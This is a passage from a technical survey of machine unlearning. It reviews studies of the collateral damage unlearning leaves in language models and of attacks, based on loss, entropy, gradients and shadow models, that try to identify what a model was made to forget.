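which is 0 when $e$ is unharmed and 1 when $e$ suffers as much as the forget set. The averages in the table give roughly 0.78 for the same cluster and 0.52 for the others. The best single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). On Llama, predictions based on such averages alone had a rank correlation with the real damage of between 0.35 and 0.60, depending on the unlearning method. Using all 80 features raised the range to 0.54–0.59. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.86 to 0.90 for one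 of the same methods, so the exact strength of the prediction is unclear.

If a forget set predicts a pattern of damage, one could try to infer the forget set from the pattern. Su and colleagues did not try this, and the ratio cannot be computed from the unlearned model alone because both halves need the perplexity before unlearning. A passage with high perplexity now may have had high perplexity all along. This might not matter for gradient ascent without a retain term, which raises perplexity so much. But with NPO, and with UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own outputs after lowering the probability of the unwanted tokens, perplexity rose by only 5% to 65% even on the forget set. Two untouched passages often differ by that much. Su and colleagues did not test RMU.

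### One event instead of a whole domain

Most real unlearning requests concern a narrower topic than virology. RWKU tests neighbouring knowledge for single famous people, but Peleg and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind don't control how close the questions are to the target. An average over such questions can show that unlearning harmed neighbouring knowledge, but not whether the damage is concentrated around one subject.

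Their own benchmark, SUITE, sorts questions into 16 tiers by how close they are to the forgotten topic. For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier asks about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the loss of the shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and space missions. Two further groups test wording. One copies the form of the forget questions but changes the subject, such as asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The other uses the word "Challenger" in an unrelated sense, such as the Challenger Deep, the deepest part of the ocean.

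The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.2-3B answers correctly after training on a simple forget and retain set, like those in earlier benchmarks. JensUn trains the model to give a refusal phrase on forget questions and to keep its original output probabilities on the others.

| Model | The shuttle | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form | Same word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
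| Original | 44.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 88.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |

RMU leaves the clearest evidence of its target. It wiped out the model's knowledge of the shuttle and lowered performance on questions that merely contained its name, while scores in every other column stayed within three points of the original model's. But it had not removed the facts about the disaster. When Peleg and colleagues supplied a fact and asked which event it belonged to, the model still revealed all 25 facts. The model had mainly learned to fail when a particular word appeared. That word would be an excellent clue for someone who didn't know what had been unlearned, but it would not settle whether the developer's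 target was the disaster, the shuttle or something else of that name.

Gradient difference also reduced accuracy on the shuttle questions to zero, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 22 points and nearly eliminated correct answers to questions of the same form. Someone who didn't know what the model was made to forget would therefore find failures almost anywhere.

A careful developer can prevent much of this damage. When Peleg and colleagues trained on their own data, which include questions about the shuttle and about other uses of the word, gradient difference averaged 45.2% on retained questions, up from 23.8% and not far below the original model's 51.1%. Their own method, JensUn++, did better still. After it had removed four topics in turn from the Llama model, accuracy on the closest tier was 38.7%, against 44.0% originally. Someone who has only the unlearned model could infer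 very little from a drop of about five points, since the original already missed more than half of these questions.

### Knowledge holes

All these measurements use questions that someone wrote in advance. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead searched for the questions on which an unlearned model fails. They define a *knowledge hole* as a prompt that meets four conditions:

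1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition separates collateral damage from intended forgetting. If the forget set explains what COVID-19 is, a question about COVID-19 does not count as a hole, even if the question is harmless.

One of the two places searched was a set of *adjacent* prompts, which a language model writes from keywords in the forget set. If a harmful passage describes mixing two chemicals to make a bomb, the prompts are harmless questions about mixing ingredients in cooking or about ordinary uses of the chemicals. These prompts don't depend on how the unlearned model behaves.

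*Latent* prompts come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. A second language model, the *policy*, receives a seed prompt and rewrites it into a new question $q$. The unlearned model gives a response $r$, and a judge model scores the pair as

$$J(q,r)=\mathbb{1}[q\text{ valid}]\,\big(10\cdot\mathbb{1}[r\text{ gibberish}]+(1-\mathbb{1}[r\text{ gibberish}])\,c(q,r)\big).$$

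An invalid question earns 0, a valid question that draws gibberish earns 10, and any other valid question earns $c(q,r)$, from 0 to 9, with more for worse answers. The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(q,r)+\lambda_{ng}N_{ng}(q)+\lambda_sN_s(q)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda_{en}H(\pi).$$

The two $N$ terms reward questions that differ from earlier ones in wording and in meaning. The entropy term $H$ encourages variety, and the divergence term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ keeps the policy close to a reference model. Ko and colleagues kept every prompt that earned the full 10 points.

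GPT-4o mini then filtered both sets, discarding invalid questions and any that a passage in the forget set could help answer. Finally, the researchers removed near-duplicates from the latent set and cut it down further.

They tested four methods. LLMU, GAKL (gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original's outputs on retained data) and NPOGD (NPO plus ordinary training on retained data) removed 50 harmful question-and-answer samples from Mistral-7B. The samples cover drugs, weapons and banned substances. For the fourth, RMU, they used the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released with their benchmark. A judge rated answers from 1 to 10. The figures in brackets are the share that scored 1, which usually means the answer was gibberish or a fragment.

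| Method | Adjacent, before | Adjacent, after | Latent, before | Latent, after | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.261 | 3.453 (38.5%) | 5.883 | 1.129 (89.4%) | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.700 → 5.076 |
| GAKL | 7.261 | 2.255 (75.2%) | 6.103 | 1.126 (89.4%) | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.700 → 5.494 |
| NPOGD | 7.261 | 3.658 (31.7%) | 6.217 | 1.187 (82.3%) | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.700 → 6.038 |
| RMU | 7.848 | 4.495 (45.7%) | 7.747 | 1.040 (98.7%) | 0.585 → 0.574 | 7.260 → 6.960 |

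MMLU scores barely changed for any of them. Another standard test, MT-Bench, which rates longer conversations out of 10, did show some damage, especially with LLMU.

The latent percentages measure how often the unlearned model failed again on prompts it had already failed, because the search kept only those prompts. The 98.7% figure means that the model failed again on about 74 of 75, which is not its failure rate on ordinary questions. The adjacent figures are more informative because nobody chose those questions for having failed, but they cover only questions built from the forget set's keywords.

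The adjacent damage also varied widely between runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time adjusting all the model's weights instead of a small added set. The average adjacent score was 5.24 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.05. Two developers who remove the same material by the same method could therefore leave evidence of very different strength about what was removed.

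The damage was hard to repair. Training the LLMU model on the failures the search had found brought adjacent scores back above 7, but harmful answers returned on 10% of the forget set with one form of training and on 90% with another. Adding the failures to the retain set and unlearning again, three times, prevented harmful answers from returning, but each new search found new failures. These results seem at odds with the small losses that Peleg and colleagues measured after training on better data. One possible reason is that they tested retained knowledge with a fixed list of questions, and nobody ran a search like Ko and colleagues' against their models. They also targeted single topics rather than a mixture of harmful requests.

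### Whether the holes cluster around the target

Someone who had the failures from such a search but not the forget set could identify the target from the failures' topics only if those topics clustered around it. Ko and colleagues used a language model to label the topics in each set of questions. After RMU, the latent failures covered topics such as viral genetics, vaccine development and virus detection, much like the adjacent questions. One was a question about how virology relates to other sciences, which the model answered with disconnected fragments. Someone who saw only this list of topics would immediately guess that the target was virology.

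The other three methods left failures across many topics, with labels including cooking, entertainment, history, folklore and mythical creatures. The GAKL model could not explain how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the NPOGD model broke down when asked how to catch a butterfly. Asked how to lose weight, the LLMU model said that freedom smells as sweet as sugarcane in Cuba. Nobody would infer from these replies that the developer had removed instructions about drugs and weapons.

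Ko and colleagues also measured diversity with the Vendi score. It compares every pair of questions, forms a matrix of their similarities, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The result is an effective number of distinct questions. The reported values are below 1, so the researchers presumably divided this number by the size of the set.

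| Method | Vendi, adjacent | Vendi, latent | Wording diversity, adjacent | Wording diversity, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.576 | 0.672 |
| GAKL | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.576 | 0.636 |
| NPOGD | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.576 | 0.583 |
| RMU | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.714 | 0.783 |

For RMU, the latent questions are no more varied in meaning than the adjacent ones, which fits the idea of a cluster. But these scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ko and colleagues used the Vendi score of the adjacent set to decide how many latent questions to keep, so the two scores were bound to be similar. The score also measures how spread out the questions are, not how far they are from the forget set. A set of questions all about butterflies would score low even if the forget set were about something unrelated. The topic labels are more direct evidence.

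Ko and colleagues' experiment doesn't by itself establish that RMU damages neighbouring knowledge while gradient methods damage everything, because almost everything else differed too. RMU was used on Zephyr to remove text from biology papers, which is one coherent subject, while the other methods were used on Mistral to remove harmful requests of several kinds. The figures from Li and colleagues and from Peleg and colleagues do suggest the same pattern for CUT, RMU and gradient difference.

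The searches also started from different seeds, which mixed questions related to the forget set with questions related to the retain set. The retain-set questions came from Wikipedia for RMU and from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, for the other methods. TruthfulQA may be the source of the folklore and mythical creatures. The RMU result is harder to explain by the seeds alone, since that search started with general Wikipedia questions in the mix and still ended up in virology.

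The filter is designed to remove questions that overlap with the forget set, but someone who has only the unlearned model would most want to find those questions. It discarded 78% of the 1,627 prompts from the RMU search but only 11% to 16% of those from the other three searches. Some of the discarded prompts were invalid, and Ko and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of harmless text in the biology papers. Still, many of the RMU model's failures probably involved knowledge it was meant to forget.

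Damage may also follow the form of the forgotten answers rather than their subject. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that take both images and text. It extracted patterns from the harmful answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or a phrase like "fill A with B", and used them to build harmless tasks on other topics. After unlearning with RMU, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost more than 79% of its response quality on these tasks, while its scores on standard image benchmarks fell only modestly. Someone who traced this damage would learn what the forgotten answers looked like, but perhaps not what they were about.

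### Searching without the original

Ko and colleagues' search comes closer to the single-model setting than their definition does. The reward depends on the question, the unlearned model's response and a judge's opinion, so the original model is used only in the evaluation afterwards. Someone with only the unlearned model would lack the seed questions, but they could substitute questions spread over an encyclopedia, run the same search, and group the failures by subject. That would be a fair test of whether damage leads back to the target, but Ko and colleagues always started the search near the target.

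Other automated methods look for weaknesses in a single model without a forget set. EvalTree (2025) sorts the questions of an existing benchmark into a tree of increasingly narrow skills and returns the branches where the model does worst. Run on MMLU, which has virology questions, it could have found the weakness in virology in the CUT version of Zephyr, but it could not find missing knowledge about Vasquez unless someone had already written questions on that subject.

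Stochastic Error Ascent, from the same year, draws its questions from a large collection of documents and uses the errors found so far to choose similar material for the next round. This suits a target surrounded by damaged knowledge, since an error near the edge of the damage would lead to others closer to the target. Both methods were tested on ordinary models, not unlearned ones. RippleBench's question generator could serve a similar purpose, because it can write questions at graded distances from any topic the stranger chooses.

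Each of these tools would also return weaknesses unrelated to unlearning. Zephyr was poor at mathematics before anyone altered it, so a search that follows errors could lead to mathematics instead of virology. The way a model fails helps somewhat to distinguish the two cases. A model that simply lacks the knowledge usually gives a fluent wrong answer, whereas one unlearned with RMU or gradient ascent often produces gibberish, which Ko and colleagues' reward favours. This difference doesn't help if the developer trains the model to refuse politely, as Peleg and colleagues did.

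Even if a search turns up gibberish, the result needs a baseline for comparison. Ko and colleagues ran their search on an early LLMU model that still gave harmful answers to 54% of the forget set. Its adjacent score was 7.155, almost the same as the original's 7.261, so unlearning had barely affected the neighbouring knowledge. Yet the search found a set of prompts on which the model averaged only 1.712. The original may well answer those prompts properly, but a search run on the original could find other prompts that it answers badly. Ko and colleagues do not report such a search, and without one, someone who has only the unlearned model can't tell how unusual a cluster of failures is. Running the same search on several models of similar size that have not been unlearned would give some idea, as would expected scores from other model families.

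## Loss, uncertainty and gradients on candidate questions

An attacker with a list of candidate questions can test each one instead of searching for damage. They feed each question to the unlearned model, measure how the model processes it, and pick the one with the most unusual value. For example, if the developer has removed only Vasquez's birthplace, the attacker might have five questions about Vasquez, including one about the birthplace. Researchers have tried loss, entropy and gradients on lists like this, and the results depend heavily on what the attacker can compare the measurements with.

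### The three measurements

For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta;x)=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\,|\,x_{<t}).$$

A model that gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each token 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Gradient ascent and gradient difference raise the loss on the forgotten answer, so the removed question might be the one with the highest loss.

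Entropy works as it did for image classifiers, except that the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens instead of class labels. The attacker can compute it without knowing the right answer. If unlearning has left no birthplace clearly more probable than the others, the entropy should rise at the point in the answer where the birthplace belongs.

The gradient norm, $\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x)\|$, measures how much a small change in the weights can change the loss. Ordinary training makes this norm small for examples the model has learned well. Unlearning moves the weights away from where training left them, which should make the norm large again for the forgotten example. At the last layer, for example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This derivative is close to 0 when the model gives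 the token a high probability and close to −1 when it gives the token a low one.

All three measurements also vary for reasons unrelated to unlearning. An unusual surname raises the loss, a question with many good answers raises the entropy, and anything the model predicts badly tends to produce a large gradient.

### Picking one question out of five

Mou and colleagues made 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B for FUMA, the most direct test of these signals. Most were trained to forget a single question and answer about either an invented author from TOFU or a celebrity from RWKU. The researchers compared the four unlearning methods mentioned in the abstract only to choose one, gradient difference. They used it to make every model they attacked, usually with 600 passes over the forgotten example.

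The attacker gets five candidate questions without their answers. In *easy mode* the other four questions come from anywhere in the collection. In *hard mode* all five concern the same person, as in the Vasquez example. Each attack scores the questions and ranks them. *Recall@k* is the share of models for which the forgotten question is among the top $k$, so blind guessing gives a recall@1 of 0.2. The *margin* shows how clearly the forgotten question $q_u$ beats its closest rival:

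$$\text{margin}=\frac{s(q_u)-\max_{q\neq q_u}s(q)}{\max_{q\neq q_u}s(q)},$$

where $s$ is the attack's score. A negative margin means that another question scored higher.

One attack uses the average loss over the question's tokens. An ensemble version has the model generate several answers, computes the loss of the question and each answer together, and keeps the lowest value. In the text-only attack, GPT-4 reads the model's answers and guesses which question the model was made to forget. One gradient attack uses the average gradient magnitude over all layers, and the other uses a ratio explained in the section on adapters below.

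| Attack | Access | Recall@1, easy | Recall@1, hard | Recall@3, hard | Margin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | none | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | – |
| GPT-4 reads the answers | text | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.718 | – |
| Question loss | probabilities | 0.198 | 0.148 | 0.663 | −0.275 |
| Question and answer loss, ensemble | probabilities | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.613 | −0.184 |
| Gradient magnitude | weights | 0.405 | 0.346 | 0.742 | −0.083 |
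| Gradient ratio, adapter to other weights | weights | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.221 |

Mou and colleagues ran these attacks on 101 models, but used GPT-4 only on the 71 that had forgotten a TOFU question. They left out the celebrities because GPT-4 might have learned the true answers in training, which could help it detect a false one. With 101 models, the standard error of a blind guesser's recall@1 is about 0.04, so no black-box attack's first choice is reliably better than a guess. GPT-4's recall@3 of 0.718 in hard mode may reflect a faint signal in the text.

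Mou and colleagues tried several refinements, none of which beat the main attacks in the table, though the paper gives no separate scores for them. They gave more weight to informative keywords, offered the model multiple-choice answers, and told it to admit when it didn't know. They also measured the entropy of the next token, the probability of the top token and of the top ten, and the Gini coefficient, which captures how unequally the model divides its probability. Finally, they compared the model's predictions at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision, because rounding the weights can undo the small changes that unlearning makes.

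### Why raw loss fails

Questions differ in difficulty even before unlearning, and these differences can be larger than the change unlearning causes. The following invented losses are for a model made to forget Vasquez's birthplace.

| Question about Vasquez | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Vasquez born? | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.9 |
| What genre does Vasquez write in? | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
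| What do Vasquez's parents do? | 1.1 | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| How did childhood shape Vasquez's themes? | 1.9 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| Which lesser-known prize did Vasquez win? | 2.3 | 2.2 | −0.1 |

Unlearning nearly tripled the loss on the birthplace question, but the attacker sees only the middle column. The birthplace ranks third in that column, so the attacker would choose the prize. The margin is $(1.4-2.2)/2.2=-0.36$. If the attacker also had the original model, they could subtract the first column, and the birthplace would stand out.

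In the experiment, ranking questions by the difference between the original and unlearned models' losses also worked better than using the unlearned model's loss alone, though it requires access to the original model. Recall@1 rose from 0.198 to 0.493 in easy mode, but only from 0.148 to 0.253 in hard mode. The gain may be smaller in hard mode because unlearning one fact about a person also disturbs the loss on other questions about them.

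Evidence from models that have not undergone unlearning also suggests that loss is a poor guide to missing knowledge. Nan, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well different measures separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* For Llama-3-8B on the factual questions in Natural Questions, perplexity achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.520, barely better than guessing. Checking whether several sampled answers agreed achieved 0.745.

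Another problem for FUMA's attacker is that gradient difference raises the loss on the answer, which the attacker doesn't have, so any change it measures in the loss on the question is a side effect. The ensemble attack adds the model's own answers, but these can have a low loss even when they are false. One of Mou and colleagues' models forgot that the invented author Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels and then gave Montreal at three successive checkpoints. If the model is confident in Montreal, the attacker can't tell from the loss on that answer that the model has forgotten Brussels.

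### What the adapter reveals

The near-perfect score depends on how Mou and colleagues changed the model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an *adapter*. Where a layer originally multiplied its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, it now computes

$$Wh+s\,BAh,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than $W$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. Only $A$ and $B$ change during unlearning. The best attack divides the average gradient magnitude in the adapter by the average magnitude in all the other weights.

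A short calculation suggests why this works. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, the gradients for the adapter are

$$\nabla_B\ell=s\,GA^{\top},\qquad \nabla_A\ell=s\,B^{\top}G.$$

They are large when $G$ points in the directions that the adapter uses, which are the directions in which unlearning moved the model. A hard question tends to produce large gradients everywhere, so dividing by the gradients elsewhere removes much of the effect of difficulty.

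To compute this ratio, the attacker has to know which weights belong to the adapter. Mou and colleagues also report what happens with other sets of weights, in easy mode:

| Gradients used | Recall@1 | Recall@2 | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter divided by other weights | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adapter only | 0.792 | 0.901 | 0.941 |
| All weights together | 0.405 | 0.633 | 0.792 |
| Other weights only | 0.327 | 0.545 | 0.713 |
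| Blind guessing | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

An attacker who can identify the adapter can more simply switch it off, which restores the original model because each of these adapters contains only the changes made by unlearning. The attacker can then ask both versions all five questions, or use the two-model attacks from the beginning of this report. The 0.990 result therefore applies when a developer releases the adapter as a separate file, and it barely belongs in the single-model setting.

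A more careful developer would add $sBA$ to $W$ and release only the sum. The gradient for the merged matrix is $G$, the same as for the frozen $W$, so the attacker's results should be close to those for "other weights only", where the recall@1 of 0.327 is about three standard errors above guessing. Unlearning therefore seems to leave a trace in the gradients of a merged model, but the attacker would choose the wrong question about two times out of three, even with only five candidates.

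Mou and colleagues argue that their attacks may also work on models whose developers change all the weights, because results hardly varied with adapter size, from rank 8 to rank 128. But even the largest adapter was separate from the rest of the model. Mou and colleagues name unlearning without adapters as a next step, and until someone tests it, the gradient ratio has no obvious equivalent for such models.

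### Longer lists of candidates

With an identifiable adapter, the attack hardly weakens as the list grows. Mou and colleagues extended the list in easy mode from 5 questions to 1,000:

| Candidates | Guessing | Recall@1, ensemble loss | Recall@1, gradient ratio | Margin, gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
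| 100 | 0.010 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The margin shrinks because a longer list is more likely to contain another question with a high ratio. With 999 other questions on the list, the forgotten question's ratio still exceeded the highest of the others by an average of 12%. Mou and colleagues don't give results on longer lists for gradients outside the adapter, which would be more relevant to a merged model.

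They also tried a search they describe as having no predefined candidates. The attack first scores RWKU's 200 names and keeps the best three, then scores every question about those three people. Out of 2,878 questions in all, it ranked the forgotten one first for 27 of 30 models (90%) and in the top three for 28 (93.3%). For the other two models, the first stage may have discarded the right person.

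This is a big step towards realistic use, since the attacker needs only a rough idea of the subject to begin. But the attacker still searches a ready-made list of names and questions from RWKU, which always includes the forgotten question in its exact wording. Someone investigating an ordinary chatbot would have to write the questions themselves, and Mou and colleagues did not test whether a differently worded question produces the same gradients.

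### Stronger forgetting and clearer traces

Mou and colleagues suggest that developers face a trade-off, because making a model forget more thoroughly also makes the forgotten question easier to find. They compare this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information draws attention to it. Their evidence comes from two experiments with the gradient ratio. In the first, they unlearned eight questions separately for different lengths of time, and the average margin rose almost sevenfold as unlearning continued. In the second, they unlearned up to 20 questions about the same author, and the margin rose about twentyfold as the forget set grew. The loss attack also improved with a larger forget set, but not with longer unlearning.

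The first experiment also shows that the trace appears before the forgetting. The attack ranked the right question first at every checkpoint, from the earliest at 100 passes. But of the ten models whose answers the researchers examined, those with fewer than 600 passes often still answered correctly. Desmet's model still said Brussels at 600 passes and switched to Montreal only at 700. Another model still said after 900 passes that Elijah Tan writes humour, although its wording had become strange and it had Tan "preach" in the genre.

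So the gradient ratio detects that someone trained the adapter on a question, whether or not the model has forgotten the answer. Recall was already perfect at the start, so longer unlearning could only widen the margin. A developer who stopped early would still reveal the question without removing the answer.

The image classifiers discussed earlier fit the trade-off better, since white-box inversion did worst where unlearning had often left the class partly intact. Mou and colleagues propose avoiding the trade-off by training the model on plausible alternatives to the old answer, so that it becomes uncertain instead of strongly avoiding one answer. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that the trade-off may not apply to every unlearning method.

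### Loss on neighbouring sentences

A single loss value reflects both the effect of unlearning and the difficulty of the text, but an attacker could also measure how the loss changes when the text changes slightly. To do this, *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) replaces each token in a sentence with probability 0.3, choosing the replacement at random from the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings. It repeats this to get 15 neighbours of the sentence and computes the model's loss on each.

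They then summarise the losses in 14 numbers. These include the loss on the original sentence, the mean, highest and lowest loss among the neighbours, the variance, and how steeply the loss changes with distance from the original. A separate text encoder measures the distances, so the method needs the model's loss on text that the attacker supplies, but not the model's weights.

Finally, a small classifier labels each sentence as retained, forgotten, or *holdout* (text used as a control). It learns from up to 1,000 labelled examples per benchmark, including some labelled as forgotten. REMIND is therefore unsuitable for someone who doesn't know the target, since they have no forgotten examples to label. An attacker could perhaps train the classifier on a model they had unlearned themselves, but Cohen and colleagues don't report testing a classifier on a different model from the one it was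 trained on.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve for separating forgotten text from the other two groups, averaged over several models. The zlib score compares the loss with the text's compressed size. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and Min-K%++ refines it. The SPV scores use the highest or average loss among neighbours.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded |
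|---|---|---|
| REMIND, random forest | 0.806 | 0.716 |
| REMIND, logistic regression | 0.778 | 0.713 |
| Zlib | 0.643 | 0.621 |
| SPV, highest neighbour loss | 0.560 | 0.515 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.538 | 0.567 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.517 | 0.549 |
| SPV, average neighbour loss | 0.512 | 0.480 |
| Loss on the sentence | 0.485 | 0.470 |
| Min-K% | 0.413 | 0.493 |

Loss on the sentence alone is again close to guessing. REMIND does much better, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage, because its classifier learned from labelled examples how to combine 14 features, whereas most baselines are single scores. A score below 0.5 suggests that a baseline ranks examples in reverse, which a few labelled examples would have corrected. When Cohen and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, REMIND's score fell to 0.286, though no baseline exceeded 0.09.

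The results also vary widely between individual models, which the averages don't show. These are the random forest's scores for the original wording. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Llama-3-8B | ELM | 0.999 |
| WMDP | Llama-3-8B | RMU | 0.944 |
| WMDP | Llama-3-8B | TAR | 0.879 |
| WMDP | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 0.847 |
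| MUSE, news | Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.828 |
| TOFU, 20 authors | Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.753 |
| MUSE, books | Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.565 |
| TOFU, 10 authors | Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.543 |

The unlearning method cannot explain all these differences, because SimNPO has both good and bad scores. The classifier may sometimes be recognising the type of text. WMDP has no holdout set, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set instead. If the three groups there come from different sources, a classifier could separate them even on a model that had forgotten nothing. TOFU is a stricter test because its questions all have the same form. REMIND performed close to chance on it when ten authors were removed. Running the classifier on the original models would show how much of the separation comes from unlearning, but Cohen and colleagues do not report doing this.

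### Sharper or flatter

Mou and colleagues found that the loss $L(\theta;x)$ curves more sharply at forgotten questions when the weights $\theta$ change and the text $x$ is held fixed. Cohen and colleagues found that the loss is flatter around forgotten questions when the text changes and the weights are held fixed. The two findings are compatible because they concern changes in different variables.

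A loss can be curved with respect to the weights but flat with respect to the text. Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and its loss is $10\theta^2$ on a forgotten sentence and on every slight rewording of it. Rewording the sentence then leaves the loss unchanged, but the second derivative with respect to the weight is 20. RMU could plausibly produce something similar. It scrambles the activations for a whole subject, so neighbouring sentences on that subject should all have a high loss, yet a small change in the weights might undo the effect.

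The curvature result is also fairly weak. Mou and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, and compared the forgotten question with four similar ones. The forgotten question's curvature was on average 0.008 standard deviations below that of the others before unlearning and 0.240 above it afterwards. A shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation would rarely be enough to pick out one question among five, although they call it a reliable signal.

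The size of the target may also matter. In FUMA, the developer removes one question and tries to preserve the others about the same person, which should leave a narrow peak in the loss. On WMDP, the forget set covers a whole domain, so the neighbours of a forgotten sentence probably belong to the forgotten subject too, which would produce a plateau of high loss. The studies also differ in their unlearning methods, and Mou and colleagues measured only the question, while Cohen and colleagues measured passages of up to a few hundred tokens. Neither group measured both kinds of curvature on the same model, so it is unclear whether the loss around a single forgotten question would be sharp or flat with respect to its wording.

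### Forgotten or never seen

A model may do badly on an example because the developer removed it or because the model never saw it. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* examines whether these cases can be told apart in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. After unlearning, the classifier gave the correct label a probability between 0 and 0.2 for large shares of both the forgotten and the unseen pictures, so the probabilities alone barely separated the two groups. The paper cites a similar result by Hayes and colleagues, who found retained examples easy to identify but could not tell forgotten examples from unseen ones from the unlearned model's scores.

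The CIFAR-100 result comes from two unlearning methods, retraining and a method based on pruning weights. For retraining it is unavoidable, because the forgotten pictures really are unseen by the new model. Accuracy figures from the same paper suggest that other methods hide the difference less well:

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | Accuracy on unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 31.1% | 31.1% |
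| Pruning | 29.4% | 29.1% |
| SCRUB | 45.7% | 36.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 51.4% | 35.2% |

After gradient ascent, the model still recognised the forgotten pictures much more often than unseen ones. An attacker should be able to use this difference, though it suggests the model had not forgotten enough. The paper's attack did not need this difference because it compares the model before and after unlearning.

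A 2026 competition posed the same problem for language models, using facts about fictional people. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli recorded the model's scores for all possible next tokens as it answered each question and summarised them by average, spread, extremes and entropy. They trained a classifier on labelled examples to classify each fact as retained, forgotten or never seen. They evaluated it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three classes and averages the results.

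| Level at which the classifier decides | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Person, averaged over several questions | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Single question | 0.288 | 0.284 |

These scores beat the competition's baseline by 0.01 to 0.04. But random guessing among three equally common groups would score about 0.33, so the classifier learned little unless the groups were very unequal in size. Combining several questions about one person helped, probably because differences in difficulty partly average out.

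The attacker can remove these differences more directly by estimating what to expect for each example. U-LiRA, an attack by Hayes and colleagues, does this with *shadow models*, which the attacker trains on similar data to stand in for the missing original model. Some shadow models learn the example and then unlearn it, while others never see it. The attacker fits a normal distribution to the probabilities from each group and checks which distribution better explains the target model's output.

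Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2025), in *Apollo*, used shadow models for an attack that uses only the predicted label. The attack is based on the idea that approximate unlearning can fail in two ways. In *under-unlearning*, the unlearned model still gives the old label to some image close to the forgotten one, although a retrained model would give it a different label. In *over-unlearning*, the unlearned model no longer gives a nearby image its old label, although a retrained model would. Either kind of image would show that the developer did not retrain the model from scratch.

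To find such a picture, the attacker starts from the suspected example $x$ and changes it in small steps. For under-unlearning, the changed picture $x'$ should minimise

$$\alpha\sum_{i:\,x\in D_i}\ell(x';\theta_i^{u})-\beta\sum_{i:\,x\notin D_i}\ell(x';\theta_i),$$

where $D_i$ is the training data of shadow model $i$, $\theta_i^u$ is a shadow model that learned $x$ and then unlearned it, and $\ell$ is the loss for the old label. A low value means that shadow models that unlearned $x$ give $x'$ the old label, while those that never saw $x$ do not. For over-unlearning, the attacker reverses both signs. The attacker then shows $x'$ to the target model and checks the label. A cheaper version avoids unlearning any shadow models and looks for pictures close to the border between two labels.

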